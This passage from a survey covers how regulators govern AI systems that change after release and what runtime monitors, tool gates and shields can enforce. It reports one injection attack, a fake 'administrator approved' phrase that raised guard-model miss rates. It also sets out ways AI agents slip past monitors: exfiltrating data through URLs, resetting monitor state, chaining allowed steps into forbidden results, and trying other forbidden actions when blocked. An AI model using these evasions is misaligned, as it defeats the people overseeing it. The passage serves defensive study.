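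A weak point in the protocol is that a manufacturer may repeat a failed test if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable after a computer fault, but every repetition gives a poor model another chance to pass by luck. The FDA does ask manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about the data.

### Which changes need a new submission

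A change is within the plan only if the plan describes it and the manufacturer follows the protocol. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's examples show where the boundary lies:

| Device | Within the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms at similar sensitivity | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
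| Skin lesion analysis | Use on phones whose cameras meet the listed minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detection of collapsed lungs in the same images |

In the first example, retraining gives the model an ability that the manufacturer had not planned, which is to predict instability in advance. The plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer may not add the claim that the model can make them on its own authority. The ventilator example shows that a plan also sets how the manufacturer decides what counts as a correct answer.

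Changes to the plan itself generally need a new submission too. The plan therefore resembles an authority ceiling, because the manufacturer cannot widen its own permission. But software does not enforce this ceiling, so a manufacturer could release an unauthorised update and face the consequences afterwards, which may include seizure of the device or a court injunction. The protection depends on the manufacturer's honesty and on its quality system, the internal procedures it uses to control and record changes. For devices in the FDA's strictest approval route, the agency must refuse a plan if it finds that the manufacturer's production controls break FDA quality rules.

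The FDA will also consider plans under which a device installs learned changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of such updates. It treats automatic updating as an evolving area. In all six of its examples, the manufacturer develops and tests each new version before release.

The guidance states that most submissions with plans concerned machine learning, but it does not include how many plans the FDA has authorised or how many updates have followed. It therefore offers no evidence on whether devices updated under a plan are as safe as devices the FDA re-examined after each change.

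### The EU rule for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act places its main product requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices and AI for listed uses such as recruitment. Before such a system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that continues to learn after sale if the developer determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

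Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and adapts to new applications every month. The documentation describes this adaptation and sets a limit on the difference in error rates between men and women. A monthly change within these terms needs no new assessment. If the company began selling the software to choose which employees to dismiss, the intended purpose would change and the exemption would not apply.

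Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes learning as automatic adaptation, which may not include engineers retraining a model by hand. But the Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes any change foreseen or planned in the first assessment, so planned retraining should not need a new assessment even if it doesn't count as learning. The recital also calls for the changes to have been assessed beforehand, whereas the article mentions only that the developer determined and documented them.

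The difference matters because, for most listed uses, including recruitment, the developer does the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body approves the planned changes. The documentation must describe them and explain how the system will continue to comply, but the Act does not prescribe a protocol as detailed as the FDA's. Many medical devices do need an independent assessor, but the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* describes the relationship between the AI Act and the EU's medical device law as unclear for devices that continue to learn.

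As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) marks the proposed amendments on the text of the Act. In late 2026 the rule therefore binds developers of systems for the listed uses unless a postponement took effect before 2 August 2026.

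### Why aviation keeps the model frozen

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a stricter approach. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. As the agency explains in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article, these would not allow a certified system to learn during operation. Developers would have to train the model offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. Operators would monitor the system in service, but the monitoring would not alter the model.

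EASA can prohibit what the AI Act permits elsewhere because the Act applies to aviation indirectly, by requiring future aviation rules to take account of its requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. The exemption for learned changes is in a different part of the Act, on conformity assessment.

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 explains what evidence the agency expects. Developers must define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data represent them, and demonstrate that the model performs well on new data and under disturbances. EASA also limits how critical the model's function may be. Aviation engineers grade airborne components by how severe the effects of a failure could be, and level A, the highest, covers catastrophic failures. EASA initially excludes levels A and B for models trained on labelled examples. Models trained on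 unlabelled data may be used only at level D, where a failure has minor effects.

The latest issue of the concept paper is still a draft. In June 2026, EASA invited comments until 12 August, and an EASA paper for a September 2026 conference called it "Proposed Issue 03". The draft adds reinforcement learning and covers systems that operate with little or no human intervention. Including reinforcement learning does not mean that systems may learn in flight, since an agent can learn by trial and error in a simulator and remain fixed afterwards.

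Freezing the model makes accidents easier to investigate, because investigators can run the exact version that was in use, but a known weakness remains until the next approved version. Despite the phrase "continuous learning", the models in the FDA's examples also stay fixed between updates. The main difference is that the FDA grants permission before the new model exists, whereas the aviation authority approves each complete change to an air traffic system.

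| | FDA plan | EU AI Act | European aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who permits the change | The FDA, when it authorises the device | The developer for most listed uses, an independent assessor for some products | The aviation authority, for each complete change to an air traffic system |
| Evidence required | A list of changes, a protocol and an assessment of risks | A description of the changes and of how the system will stay compliant | Evidence on data, learning and performance under defined conditions |
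| Test of an update | The manufacturer follows the approved protocol | The developer follows its documented method | The developer verifies the new model offline |
| Reversal | The manufacturer explains whether it has a plan to restore an earlier version | The developer must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Monitoring reveals the problem, and restoring the old model is another controlled change |

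Reversing a change receives less attention than approving one. The FDA raises reversal in a single question near the end of a long appendix, and only "if applicable", while Soni's gate for self-improving systems accepts a change only if it can be reversed in one step. Restoring an earlier model may also not solve the problem. If the manufacturer retrained the alarm software because hospitals had switched to new sensors, the earlier version would perform poorly with them. Restoring the old model also does not undo treatment that doctors chose because of a wrong result. The FDA addresses this more usefully by asking whether the manufacturer will run stored patient data through the updated model and tell patients if the results differ in a clinically important way.

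### Plans for general-purpose models

All these arrangements depend on a declared purpose. A change under an FDA plan must keep the device within its intended use, the EU exemption does not cover a new purpose, and EASA expects developers to define the operating conditions. A general-purpose language model has no comparable boundary. The same model may draft contracts and answer medical questions, and one round of training can change how well it does both.

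The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, each with its own test. The developer of a language model could plan to improve the model's answers about medicines, but could not list in advance how that training would affect everything else the model does. In the FDA's example, the alarm software gained one unexpected ability and the manufacturer noticed it. A model with thousands of uses could gain or lose many abilities between versions, and tests written beforehand would cover only those that somebody had anticipated.

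A plan could instead list limits that every new version must respect, like the boundaries the FDA suggests for automatic updates. The company with the repair agent could write a plan that allows retraining on successful repairs every few weeks, as long as the rate of test edits stays below a bound and the list of protected files does not change. Giving the agent a new tool would require fresh permission. This is practical because the agent has one job and its logs record every test edit. For a general-purpose model, the limits would cover only the dangers the developer already knew about.

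Regulators can also approve the product that contains the model. A manufacturer that builds an X-ray tool on a general-purpose model could treat each new version of the model as a planned change and test it on X-rays before release. The manufacturer would need to control when the new version takes effect, because a supplier that replaced the model without notice would bypass the protocol. Article 43(4) likewise applies to a general-purpose model only as part of a high-risk system. EASA's draft is similar, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on its opening chapters. The draft would allow ready-made language models for functions of limited criticality, after careful evaluation, and treats artificial general intelligence as currently impossible to certify.

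Product approval does not test the model's other uses. A new version might read X-rays just as accurately as the old one but give better instructions for breaking into a computer network. The X-ray tests would not reveal this, and the manufacturer would have no reason to look for it.

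## What a runtime monitor can enforce

Update gates and regulators assess a model before it goes into service. A runtime monitor checks each step against a stated requirement while the system is working, whatever the model has learned. It can enforce only some requirements, because it has information only about the steps taken so far in the current run.

### Halting a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that can respond to a forbidden step only by halting the program before it happens. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor are examples. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are requirements for which every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

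The proof rests on two limits of the monitor. It cannot compare the run with other runs, so whether a run meets the requirement must depend on that run alone. It also cannot observe future steps, so it cannot allow a bad beginning that later steps might correct, because the program might stop first. Suppose the company requires the repair agent to run the tests at some point after every edit. A run with an edit and no test yet may still comply, but if the monitor allows the edit, the agent may never run the tests. The monitor can be sure of preventing an untested edit only by halting the agent before its first edit, which rules out all repairs.

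Schneider's own example is almost the same as the company's ban on sending anything outside after reading a secret. It takes the form of a security automaton, a small machine that keeps track of what the monitor needs to remember. This one has two states:

`start → NO SECRET READ → (reads a secret) → SECRET READ → (tries to send) → HALT`

Every other step leaves the state unchanged. Here are two runs of the repair agent:

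| Step | First run | State | Second run | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends a query to an outside server | No secret read | Reads a password file | Secret read |
| 2 | Reads a password file | Secret read | Edits the code | Secret read |
| 3 | Runs the tests | Secret read | Tries to send a bug summary outside | Halted |

The monitor allows the first run because the query came before the secret. It halts the second run even if the summary contains no secret, because the rule forbids all sending from that point on.

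The automaton depends on accurate definitions of "read" and "send". A program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and Schneider points out that the definition must include them all. The repair agent could, for example, put a password in the address of a web page it requests. The program must also be unable to change the monitor's state, or the agent could reset it to "no secret read". If these conditions hold, an operator can run several monitors side by side to enforce all their rules.

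### Holding actions back and releasing them later

A monitor with more ways to intervene can enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, analysed edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. Such a monitor can withhold an action, let the program continue as if the action had happened, and carry it out only when the whole sequence is acceptable.

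To solve the problem with the test rule, the monitor puts the agent's edits into a private copy of the code and lets the agent continue as if they had taken effect. When the agent runs the tests on that copy, the monitor releases the edits and the test run together. If the agent never runs the tests, the edits never reach the real code. Databases use the same idea when they apply all the steps of a transaction or none of them.

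Edit automata can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, along with other requirements that Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when the run so far complies at infinitely many points. The test rule qualifies if the agent keeps returning to a state with no untested edits. A rule that the agent must eventually close every file it opens doesn't qualify, because the agent could always open the next file before closing the last one. It would eventually close every file but always have one open, so the monitor would never reach a point where it could release all the actions so far.

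Suppression also fails when the program needs a real response from outside. For example, a monitor cannot hold back an email until it has seen the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Delaying a time-dependent action may change its effect. A monitor may also be unable to insert an action if it lacks the necessary password or key.

### Events that a monitor can see but not prevent

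A monitor cannot control some events, such as the passage of time. For example, a rule that a service must never keep a user waiting for more than 60 seconds is a safety property, because a violation is clear as soon as the 60 seconds are over. But Schneider observes that no monitor can enforce this rule by halting the program, since time keeps passing after the program halts. Halting would enforce a limit of 60 program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps.

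Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built into the theory the distinction between actions that a monitor can control and those it can only observe. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), on the EU's data protection law, also distinguishes between events that a monitor can suppress and those it can cause. A monitor can enforce a ban on using someone's data if it can suppress the use. To enforce a duty to delete the data, it must be able to cause the deletion.

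For a ban, what matters is whether the monitor can prevent the event that completes a violation. Consider two rules for the repair agent:

- **No writes after an engineer revokes access.** The monitor cannot prevent the revocation, but it can block the write that would follow. It can enforce the rule exactly.
- **No secrets in the working folder when a contractor logs in.** The login completes the violation, and the monitor can only observe it. To be safe, it must keep secrets out of the folder at all times, which also forbids uses that the rule allows.

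### Gates on an AI agent's tools

Software agents act by calling tools that send email, transfer money or change files. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to gates that decide on each call before it takes effect. In the paper's example, an assistant must not email personal information to unapproved recipients, transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day, or send anything after the user revokes access.

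Ray first assumes that every check available to the gate, such as whether an email contains personal information, returns the correct answer. A gate should be sound, meaning it lets no violation through, and transparent, meaning it never alters a compliant run. Ray proves that a gate can be both exactly when the rule is a safety property that permits at least one run and the gate can store enough of the past to tell whether the next action would break the rule. To enforce the transfer limit, the gate must store a running total for each recipient and day.

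Such gates are weaker than edit automata. Ray's example is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but a gate must decide immediately. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may disrupt a run that would have complied. Letting the gate substitute a different action does not enable it to enforce any more rules.

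A set of rules that can never block anything is probably a mistake, so an engineer might want a program that checks for this. No program can do this check correctly for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero. The check is possible for a restricted class of rules, which includes daily limits and revocation.

In practice, a learned judge has to decide whether an email contains personal information, and it makes mistakes. If the gate does not affect which situations the agent meets, no software built around the judge's score can achieve a better trade-off between missed violations and false blocks than the information in that score allows. Misses also accumulate over a run, like an update gate's errors. If one call in ten is a violation and the judge independently misses 5% of violations, the chance that at least one gets through in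 20 calls is about 10%.

The operator can set the judge's threshold with a conformal method, which uses past violations to limit the miss rate. Limiting the miss rate to 0.25% per call is enough to keep the risk of a miss below 5% over 20 calls. The guarantee holds if the past violations are representative, but the method may find no threshold that meets the limit and block everything. This happened with all 23 judges when Ray set the limit at 5%. The test set had only 35 violations, and each calibration used half of them. As in conformal policy control, the calibration adds one imaginary violation and counts it as missed, so even if a judge catches all 18 real violations, the calculated miss rate is 1 in 19, or 5.3%. At a limit of 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

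An attacker can also change what the judge reads. When Ray added a 16-token phrase claiming that an administrator had approved the request, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by η per call, the bound on the risk over H calls grows by H × η. With 20 calls and an increase of 20 points, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the risk.

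Finally, blocking a call changes what the agent does next. One agent may give up after a refusal, while another tries a different forbidden action. The two can look identical in logs recorded without a gate, so those logs cannot show how well a gate would work. Ray therefore ran a small agent 949 times under each of three conditions:

| | No gate | 7B judge | 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | None | 12% | 78% |
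| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| User tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The 3B judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. The 7B judge's effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, the 7B judge prevented 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray attributes these new attacks to the agent's reaction to being blocked, although some could be due to chance if the agent's choices were partly random.

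### Allowed actions that add up to a forbidden result

Many agent systems check each tool call separately. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a series of calls can pass every check and still break a rule about the whole task. In one test, an agent based on the model Qwen3-30B shared details from a user's calendar. The user's consent covered each disclosure, but there was also a limit on the total.

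Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented every failure and blocked none of the harmless control runs. The rule is a safety property, like Ray's transfer limit, so a single monitor that records earlier disclosures can enforce it. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

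A monitor needs more than memory to enforce rules about what a disclosure may depend on. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Slots 10 and 11 are both free. The assistant offers slot 10 when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is a confidential job interview. Each offer is acceptable by itself, but anyone who learns the pattern can infer from the offer whether the user has an interview.

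The violation can be seen only by comparing the two runs. Any single run could have come from an assistant that always offers the same slot and so reveals nothing. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore accept every such run, and Pandey and colleagues prove that it detects none of these violations. The result holds for any monitor that observes only one run, however capable the model inside it. Schneider had already excluded rules about information flow from what a monitor can enforce, for the same reason.

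Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models on the example. When the models judged one action at a time, eight of them approved every step in all 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in three trials, but it also blocked a step in a harmless control. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged all 30 pairs and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17.

A difference between runs does not prove a leak when an agent's choices are partly random. An assistant that picks a free slot at random will make different offers in different runs, even if the offers reveal nothing. An auditor then needs many runs of each kind to see whether the offers depend on the secret, and the evidence is still only statistical. In 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers found no leak, which puts the leak rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had wrongly indicated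 a leak because the software counted a word in the replies, although the slots offered were the same.

An operator who can watch only one run at a time can enforce a stricter rule and accept the false alarms. For example, the ban on all sending after the repair agent reads a secret also stops harmless messages, but the monitor need not determine whether a message depends on the secret. The operator can also withhold sensitive information, such as by giving the scheduling assistant a calendar that shows only free and busy times. The assistant then cannot reveal why someone is busy, but it also cannot use those reasons to make better suggestions.

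### From a proof to two monitors

In a physical system, an action may break no rule now but make a later accident unavoidable, as when a train accelerates towards a red signal. The monitor therefore needs a model of how the train moves and a proof of which actions leave it able to stop.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) introduced a method of this kind called justified speculative control. An engineer writes a model of the controller and its surroundings, in which the controller may choose among several actions. The engineer then proves, using a program that checks each step of the proof, that the system stays safe whichever of those actions the controller picks. Software derives two monitors from the proved model. The controller monitor checks that the proof covers a proposed action. The model monitor checks that the last action had an effect the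 model allows.

At each step, the learning agent follows this procedure:

1. The model monitor compares the previous state, the last action and the current state with the model.
2. If they agree, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If they disagree, the agent may choose any action at all.
4. The agent acts, observes the result and learns from it.

A simple train model, which Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use as their starting point, shows how the controller monitor works. The train is at position x with speed v and must stop by position e. Every T seconds, it either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A. Braking to a stop from speed v takes a distance of v²/2B. The train may accelerate only if it could do so for a full T seconds and then still stop in time:

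x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

The first three terms give the train's position after it accelerates, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second, with A = 0.5, B = 1 and T = 2. Accelerating and then stopping takes 40 + 1 + 220.5 = 261.5 metres. If the limit is 300 metres away, the monitor allows the train to accelerate. Two seconds later, the train is moving at 21 metres per second and has 259 metres left. Accelerating again and then stopping would take 42 + 1 + 242 = 285 metres, so the monitor permits only braking. Braking from 21 metres per second takes 220.5 metres, so the train stops 38.5 metres before the limit.

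The model monitor then checks whether the brakes work as expected. After two seconds of braking, the train should have slowed from 21 to 19 metres per second. Suppose the rails are wet and it has slowed only to 20. The brakes are then slowing the train at half the assumed rate, and the model monitor reports a mismatch. At that rate, the train needs 400 metres to stop but has only 218 left, so it will pass the limit whatever it does next. The model monitor detects a false assumption only after the train has relied on it, which may be too late to prevent an accident.

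The guarantee ends at that point. Fulton and Platzer let the agent choose freely after a mismatch because the list of safe actions came from a model now known to be wrong. They also tested a version that rewards the agent for returning to conditions the model describes.

Their experiments used a simulated car that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, they tested the learned policies from 12,848 starting positions. An ordinary policy crashed from 10,492 of them and followed the other car properly from 72. The policy trained with the monitors never crashed, but it followed properly from only 473 positions and fell too far behind from the rest.

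In a second experiment, a random disturbance sometimes moved the cars closer together, which the model did not allow for. The monitored policy then crashed from 5 positions and the ordinary one from 10,561. The proof did not cover this case, so the result is evidence only about small disturbances in one simple simulation. With a disturbance on half of the steps, rewarding a return to modelled conditions reduced the number of positions that led to a crash from 41 to 34.

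### Learning the model's parameters during use

Feng and colleagues prove safety for a whole family of models and let the train learn which members are possible. An engineer could instead allow for wet rails by assuming weak brakes from the start, but the train would then be slow on dry days. In one example, a commanded acceleration of u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The monitor uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If these are 0.6 and 0.1, full braking (u = −1) slows the train by at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 m/s², and the train must allow 400 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 0.85 m/s² and the train needs to allow only about 235 metres.

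The engineer does the proof once, before the train runs, leaving the bounds as symbols. One condition is that tighter bounds must never make a safe state unsafe. While the train runs, the software only has to insert the latest bounds into the formula. If a proposed action violates the formula, the software brakes instead.

Measurements contain noise, so every new bound could be wrong. As with some update gates, the operator sets an error budget for the whole run, and each bound that the system tightens from measurements uses part of it. When the budget runs out, the existing bounds stay in place. Averaging measurements allows a smaller margin for the same share of the budget. With a noise level of 0.1 and an error probability of one in 100 million, a single measurement needs a margin of about 0.56, while the average of 25 needs 0.11. On a track whose slope varies, though, older measurements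 were taken further back and are less useful for estimating the slope at the current position.

The learning agent may decide when to spend the budget and which measurements to combine, but it may not see the measurements' values before deciding or reuse them in a later step. Otherwise, it could keep the most favourable measurements and discard the rest. Feng and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the system stays safe for the whole run with at least the chosen probability.

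They compared three versions of each agent in simulation. A higher return means better performance.

| Task | Training crashes without monitor | Return without monitor | Return with fixed bounds | Return with learned bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
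| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither monitored version crashed, as the theorem predicts for simulations that match its assumptions. Learned bounds recovered much of the performance lost with fixed bounds. With fixed bounds, for example, the robot could not learn to cross the river because it was never allowed to act on what it saw. On a real train, the guarantee would still depend on the model having the right form. If the brakes faded as they heated up, θ would not be constant, and bounds from earlier measurements could be wrong.

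### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, needs no proof about the learned controller either. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but is unverified, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them. The complex controller runs as long as the simple one could still bring the system to safety. The switch must transfer control before the simple controller loses that ability, so it has to check at least one control period ahead.

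In the train example, when the train has 259 metres left at 21 metres per second and the learned driver proposes to accelerate, the switch hands control to the simple controller, which brakes fully. Justified speculative control would leave the learned driver in charge and remove only the unsafe options. If the driver could choose any braking rate, it might pick a gentle 0.5 metres per second squared for the next two seconds. The train would travel 41 metres in that time and need another 200 to stop, so it would stay within the 259 metres and give passengers a more comfortable ride. Fulton and Platzer see a further advantage in carrying over the proof about the controller as well as the controller itself.

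Simplex is more predictable when the model is wrong. A Simplex switch that also checked the model could respond to the wet rails by braking, whereas the basic form of justified speculative control would allow any action. Neither could guarantee that the train stops in time, but full braking would reduce the train's speed when it reaches the limit.

The arrangement requires a simple controller that is safe in every state where the switch might activate it. The repair company can choose one easily, since its fallback can restore the last tested version of the code and call an engineer. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback must be able to fly. The trusted base includes the switch, the fallback, the sensors and the calculation of when the fallback can still succeed.

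## Shields that block unsafe actions during learning and use

A shield is a runtime monitor that uses a model of the environment to block or replace actions that could lead to a violation. The train's controller monitor works in a similar way, but an engineer had to derive and prove its braking formula. If the model has finitely many states, software can compute the safe actions automatically. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The shield protects the system from the first training step, before the agent has learned anything.

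### Building a shield

Suppose the rule is that the repair agent must send nothing outside the company once it has read a secret, and its reports go out through a mail server it cannot control. In each step, the agent acts, and then the server either sends any report that was already waiting or keeps holding it.

The shield needs a model of the environment, which here records only whether a report is waiting. It also needs an automaton for the rule, with the states "no secret read", "secret read" and "rule broken". Together they give five states. The last three columns show where each action can lead:

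| State | Report waiting | Secret read | Edit code | Read secret | Queue report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | A | C | B |
| B | Yes | No | A or B | D or E | B |
| C | No | Yes | C | C | D |
| D | Yes | Yes | D or E | D or E | D or E |
| E | Rule broken | | | | |

Software treats this as a game in which the agent chooses the actions and the environment chooses the worst outcome that the model allows. It first removes E. It then removes any state where every action could lead out of the remaining set. This removes D because the server may send the report no matter what the agent does. A, B and C stay because editing code never leads out of them. These three states are the winning region, from which the agent can always avoid a violation.

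The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome lies in the winning region. It therefore blocks reading a secret in B and queuing a report in C, and allows all other actions in A, B and C. Queuing a report does not itself break the rule, so a monitor that checked only the current step would allow it in C, and nobody could then stop the server. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is safe and as permissive as the model allows.

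Their own example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Its valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. Since up to 2 litres may flow in each second while none flows out, the shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and software built the shield in less than a second.

### Offering actions or correcting them

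A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's chosen action if that action is unsafe. With a list, the agent in effect learns in a decision process that lacks the unsafe actions. A learning algorithm that normally converges to the best policy will therefore converge to the best policy the shield permits.

Correction also works for an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. But during training, the developer must decide what the agent should learn from a blocked choice. A penalty makes the agent less likely to repeat the choice but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids it. If the developer instead credits the blocked action with the reward its replacement earned, the agent does not learn to stop proposing it. Either way, the shield must stay in place after training. *RECREG* gives blocked actions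 a value of zero, so it never ranks them above permitted ones as long as rewards are not negative.

Convergence under correction also requires that the rule for choosing a replacement action stay fixed and that the agent be able to observe the shield's state, such as whether the agent has already read a secret.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe one. They tested shields in two grid worlds, a car simulation, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. In the grid worlds, only unshielded agents broke the rules, and shielded agents tended to learn faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when a submarine must surface and did not change the agent's performance. These early results showed that a shield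 does not have to slow learning, at least in small problems where researchers could write a good model by hand.

### Rules that tolerate some risk

A classical shield blocks every action that might lead to a violation, however unlikely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a corridor with slippery cells and a pit. It allowed only 2% of the choices made by an agent trained purely for reward. An operator might prefer to tolerate a small probability of failure.

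In each state, the usual shield blocks an action if it would raise the lowest failure probability the agent can still achieve by more than a local threshold. One of the paper's examples shows why this gives no overall guarantee. A robot makes two choices, each between a safe route and a shortcut that fails 10% of the time, and then takes a final step that also fails 10% of the time.

| Shortcuts taken | Probability of failure |
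|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 19% |
| Both | 27.1% |

Suppose the overall limit on failure probability is 20%, and each of two shortcuts raises the lowest achievable failure probability from 10% to 19%. A threshold that allows this probability to double permits both shortcuts, and a robot that takes both exceeds the limit. If there were 20 such shortcuts in a row, a robot that took them all would fail 89% of the time. A threshold strict enough to block the shortcuts would also stop a robot that would take only one.

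A shield with memory can solve this problem by blocking the second shortcut only after the robot has taken the first, but memory does not help when the other risky choice lies on a path the robot did not take.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues prove this with a small example. Chance sends an agent left or right with equal probability. On either side, the agent can take a safe action or a risky one that always ends in failure. The probability of failure may not exceed 50%.

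| Plan for the left | Plan for the right | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% |
| Risky | Safe | 50% |
| Safe | Risky | 50% |
| Risky | Risky | 100% |

A fully permissive shield must not interfere with any plan that keeps to the limit, and a safe shield must change the plan that is risky on both sides. Suppose the agent arrives on the left and proposes the risky action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that would have acted safely on the right. If the shield allows the action, it must block the risky action on the right, and so it interferes with an agent that would have acted safely on the left.

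The shield cannot distinguish these agents because each run follows only one of the possible paths. Similarly, a monitor cannot determine from one run whether a scheduling assistant's offers depend on a secret. The paper extends the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 100%. When the limit is zero, a classical shield is both safe and fully permissive.

Heck and colleagues therefore study compromises. An optimistic shield allows an action if the agent could still meet the limit by acting as safely as possible on every path it did not take. A pessimistic shield allows an action only if the agent would meet the limit even after acting as dangerously as possible on those paths. A saturated shield is safe and could not permit any further plan without becoming unsafe. In the example, they behave as follows:

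| Shield | Risky action on the left | Risky action on the right | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Allowed | Allowed | 100% |
| Pessimistic | Blocked | Blocked | 0% |
| Saturated, favouring the left | Allowed | Blocked | 50% |
| Saturated, evenly divided | Allowed up to half the time | Allowed up to half the time | 50% |

The optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable plan, but it lets the worst plan through. The pessimistic shield is always safe but blocks acceptable plans. A saturated shield always exists, though the paper gives no algorithm that computes a complete one. Software builds towards one from a log of the agent's past choices. It starts with the classical shield and considers the logged choices one by one. It permits a choice if the worst combination of all permitted choices still meets the limit, and otherwise leaves it blocked. The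 order matters because permitting one choice can use up the allowance that a more useful choice needs later.

The software can also add choices while the agent is in use, but only between episodes. If it updated the shield during an episode, it would add the risky action on the left when the agent went left, and the one on the right when the agent went right. An agent that took the risky action on either side would then fail every time, even though each updated shield was safe.

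In the experiments, the pessimistic shield was overly conservative and the optimistic one had no advantage over a local threshold. Shields built from logs did better. These results are for an agent trained purely for reward, with a failure limit of 20%:

| Task | Failures with no shield | Choices allowed, classical | Failures and choices allowed, local threshold | Failures and choices allowed, built from logs |
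|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Drone, first map | 24.0% | 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Drone, second map | 91.2% | 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% |

The local threshold exceeded the limit in two of the four tasks. On the second drone map it met the limit and allowed more than the shield built from logs, but the method did not guarantee this. In most tasks, the shield built from logs was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 additions.

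Logs help less when the agent's behaviour varies a lot. For an agent that acted at random on the first drone map, the logged shield allowed 72% of choices, the same as the classical one, probably because such an agent rarely repeats a whole history. A version that looked only at the current state allowed 81% and still kept failures below 3%. On other tasks, that version was much less permissive because it could not account for earlier risks.

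### Letting the agent divide a violation budget

These shields require the exact probability of every transition. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) replaces each probability with a range estimated from samples. If an action never leads to a pit in 10 trials, a 95% interval for the probability of a fall runs from 0 to 31%. After 1,000 trials without a fall, the upper limit drops to 0.4%. The full method uses wider intervals because all of them must be correct at once with 95% confidence. Samples alone cannot show that a transition is impossible, so the designer must know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for those that do.

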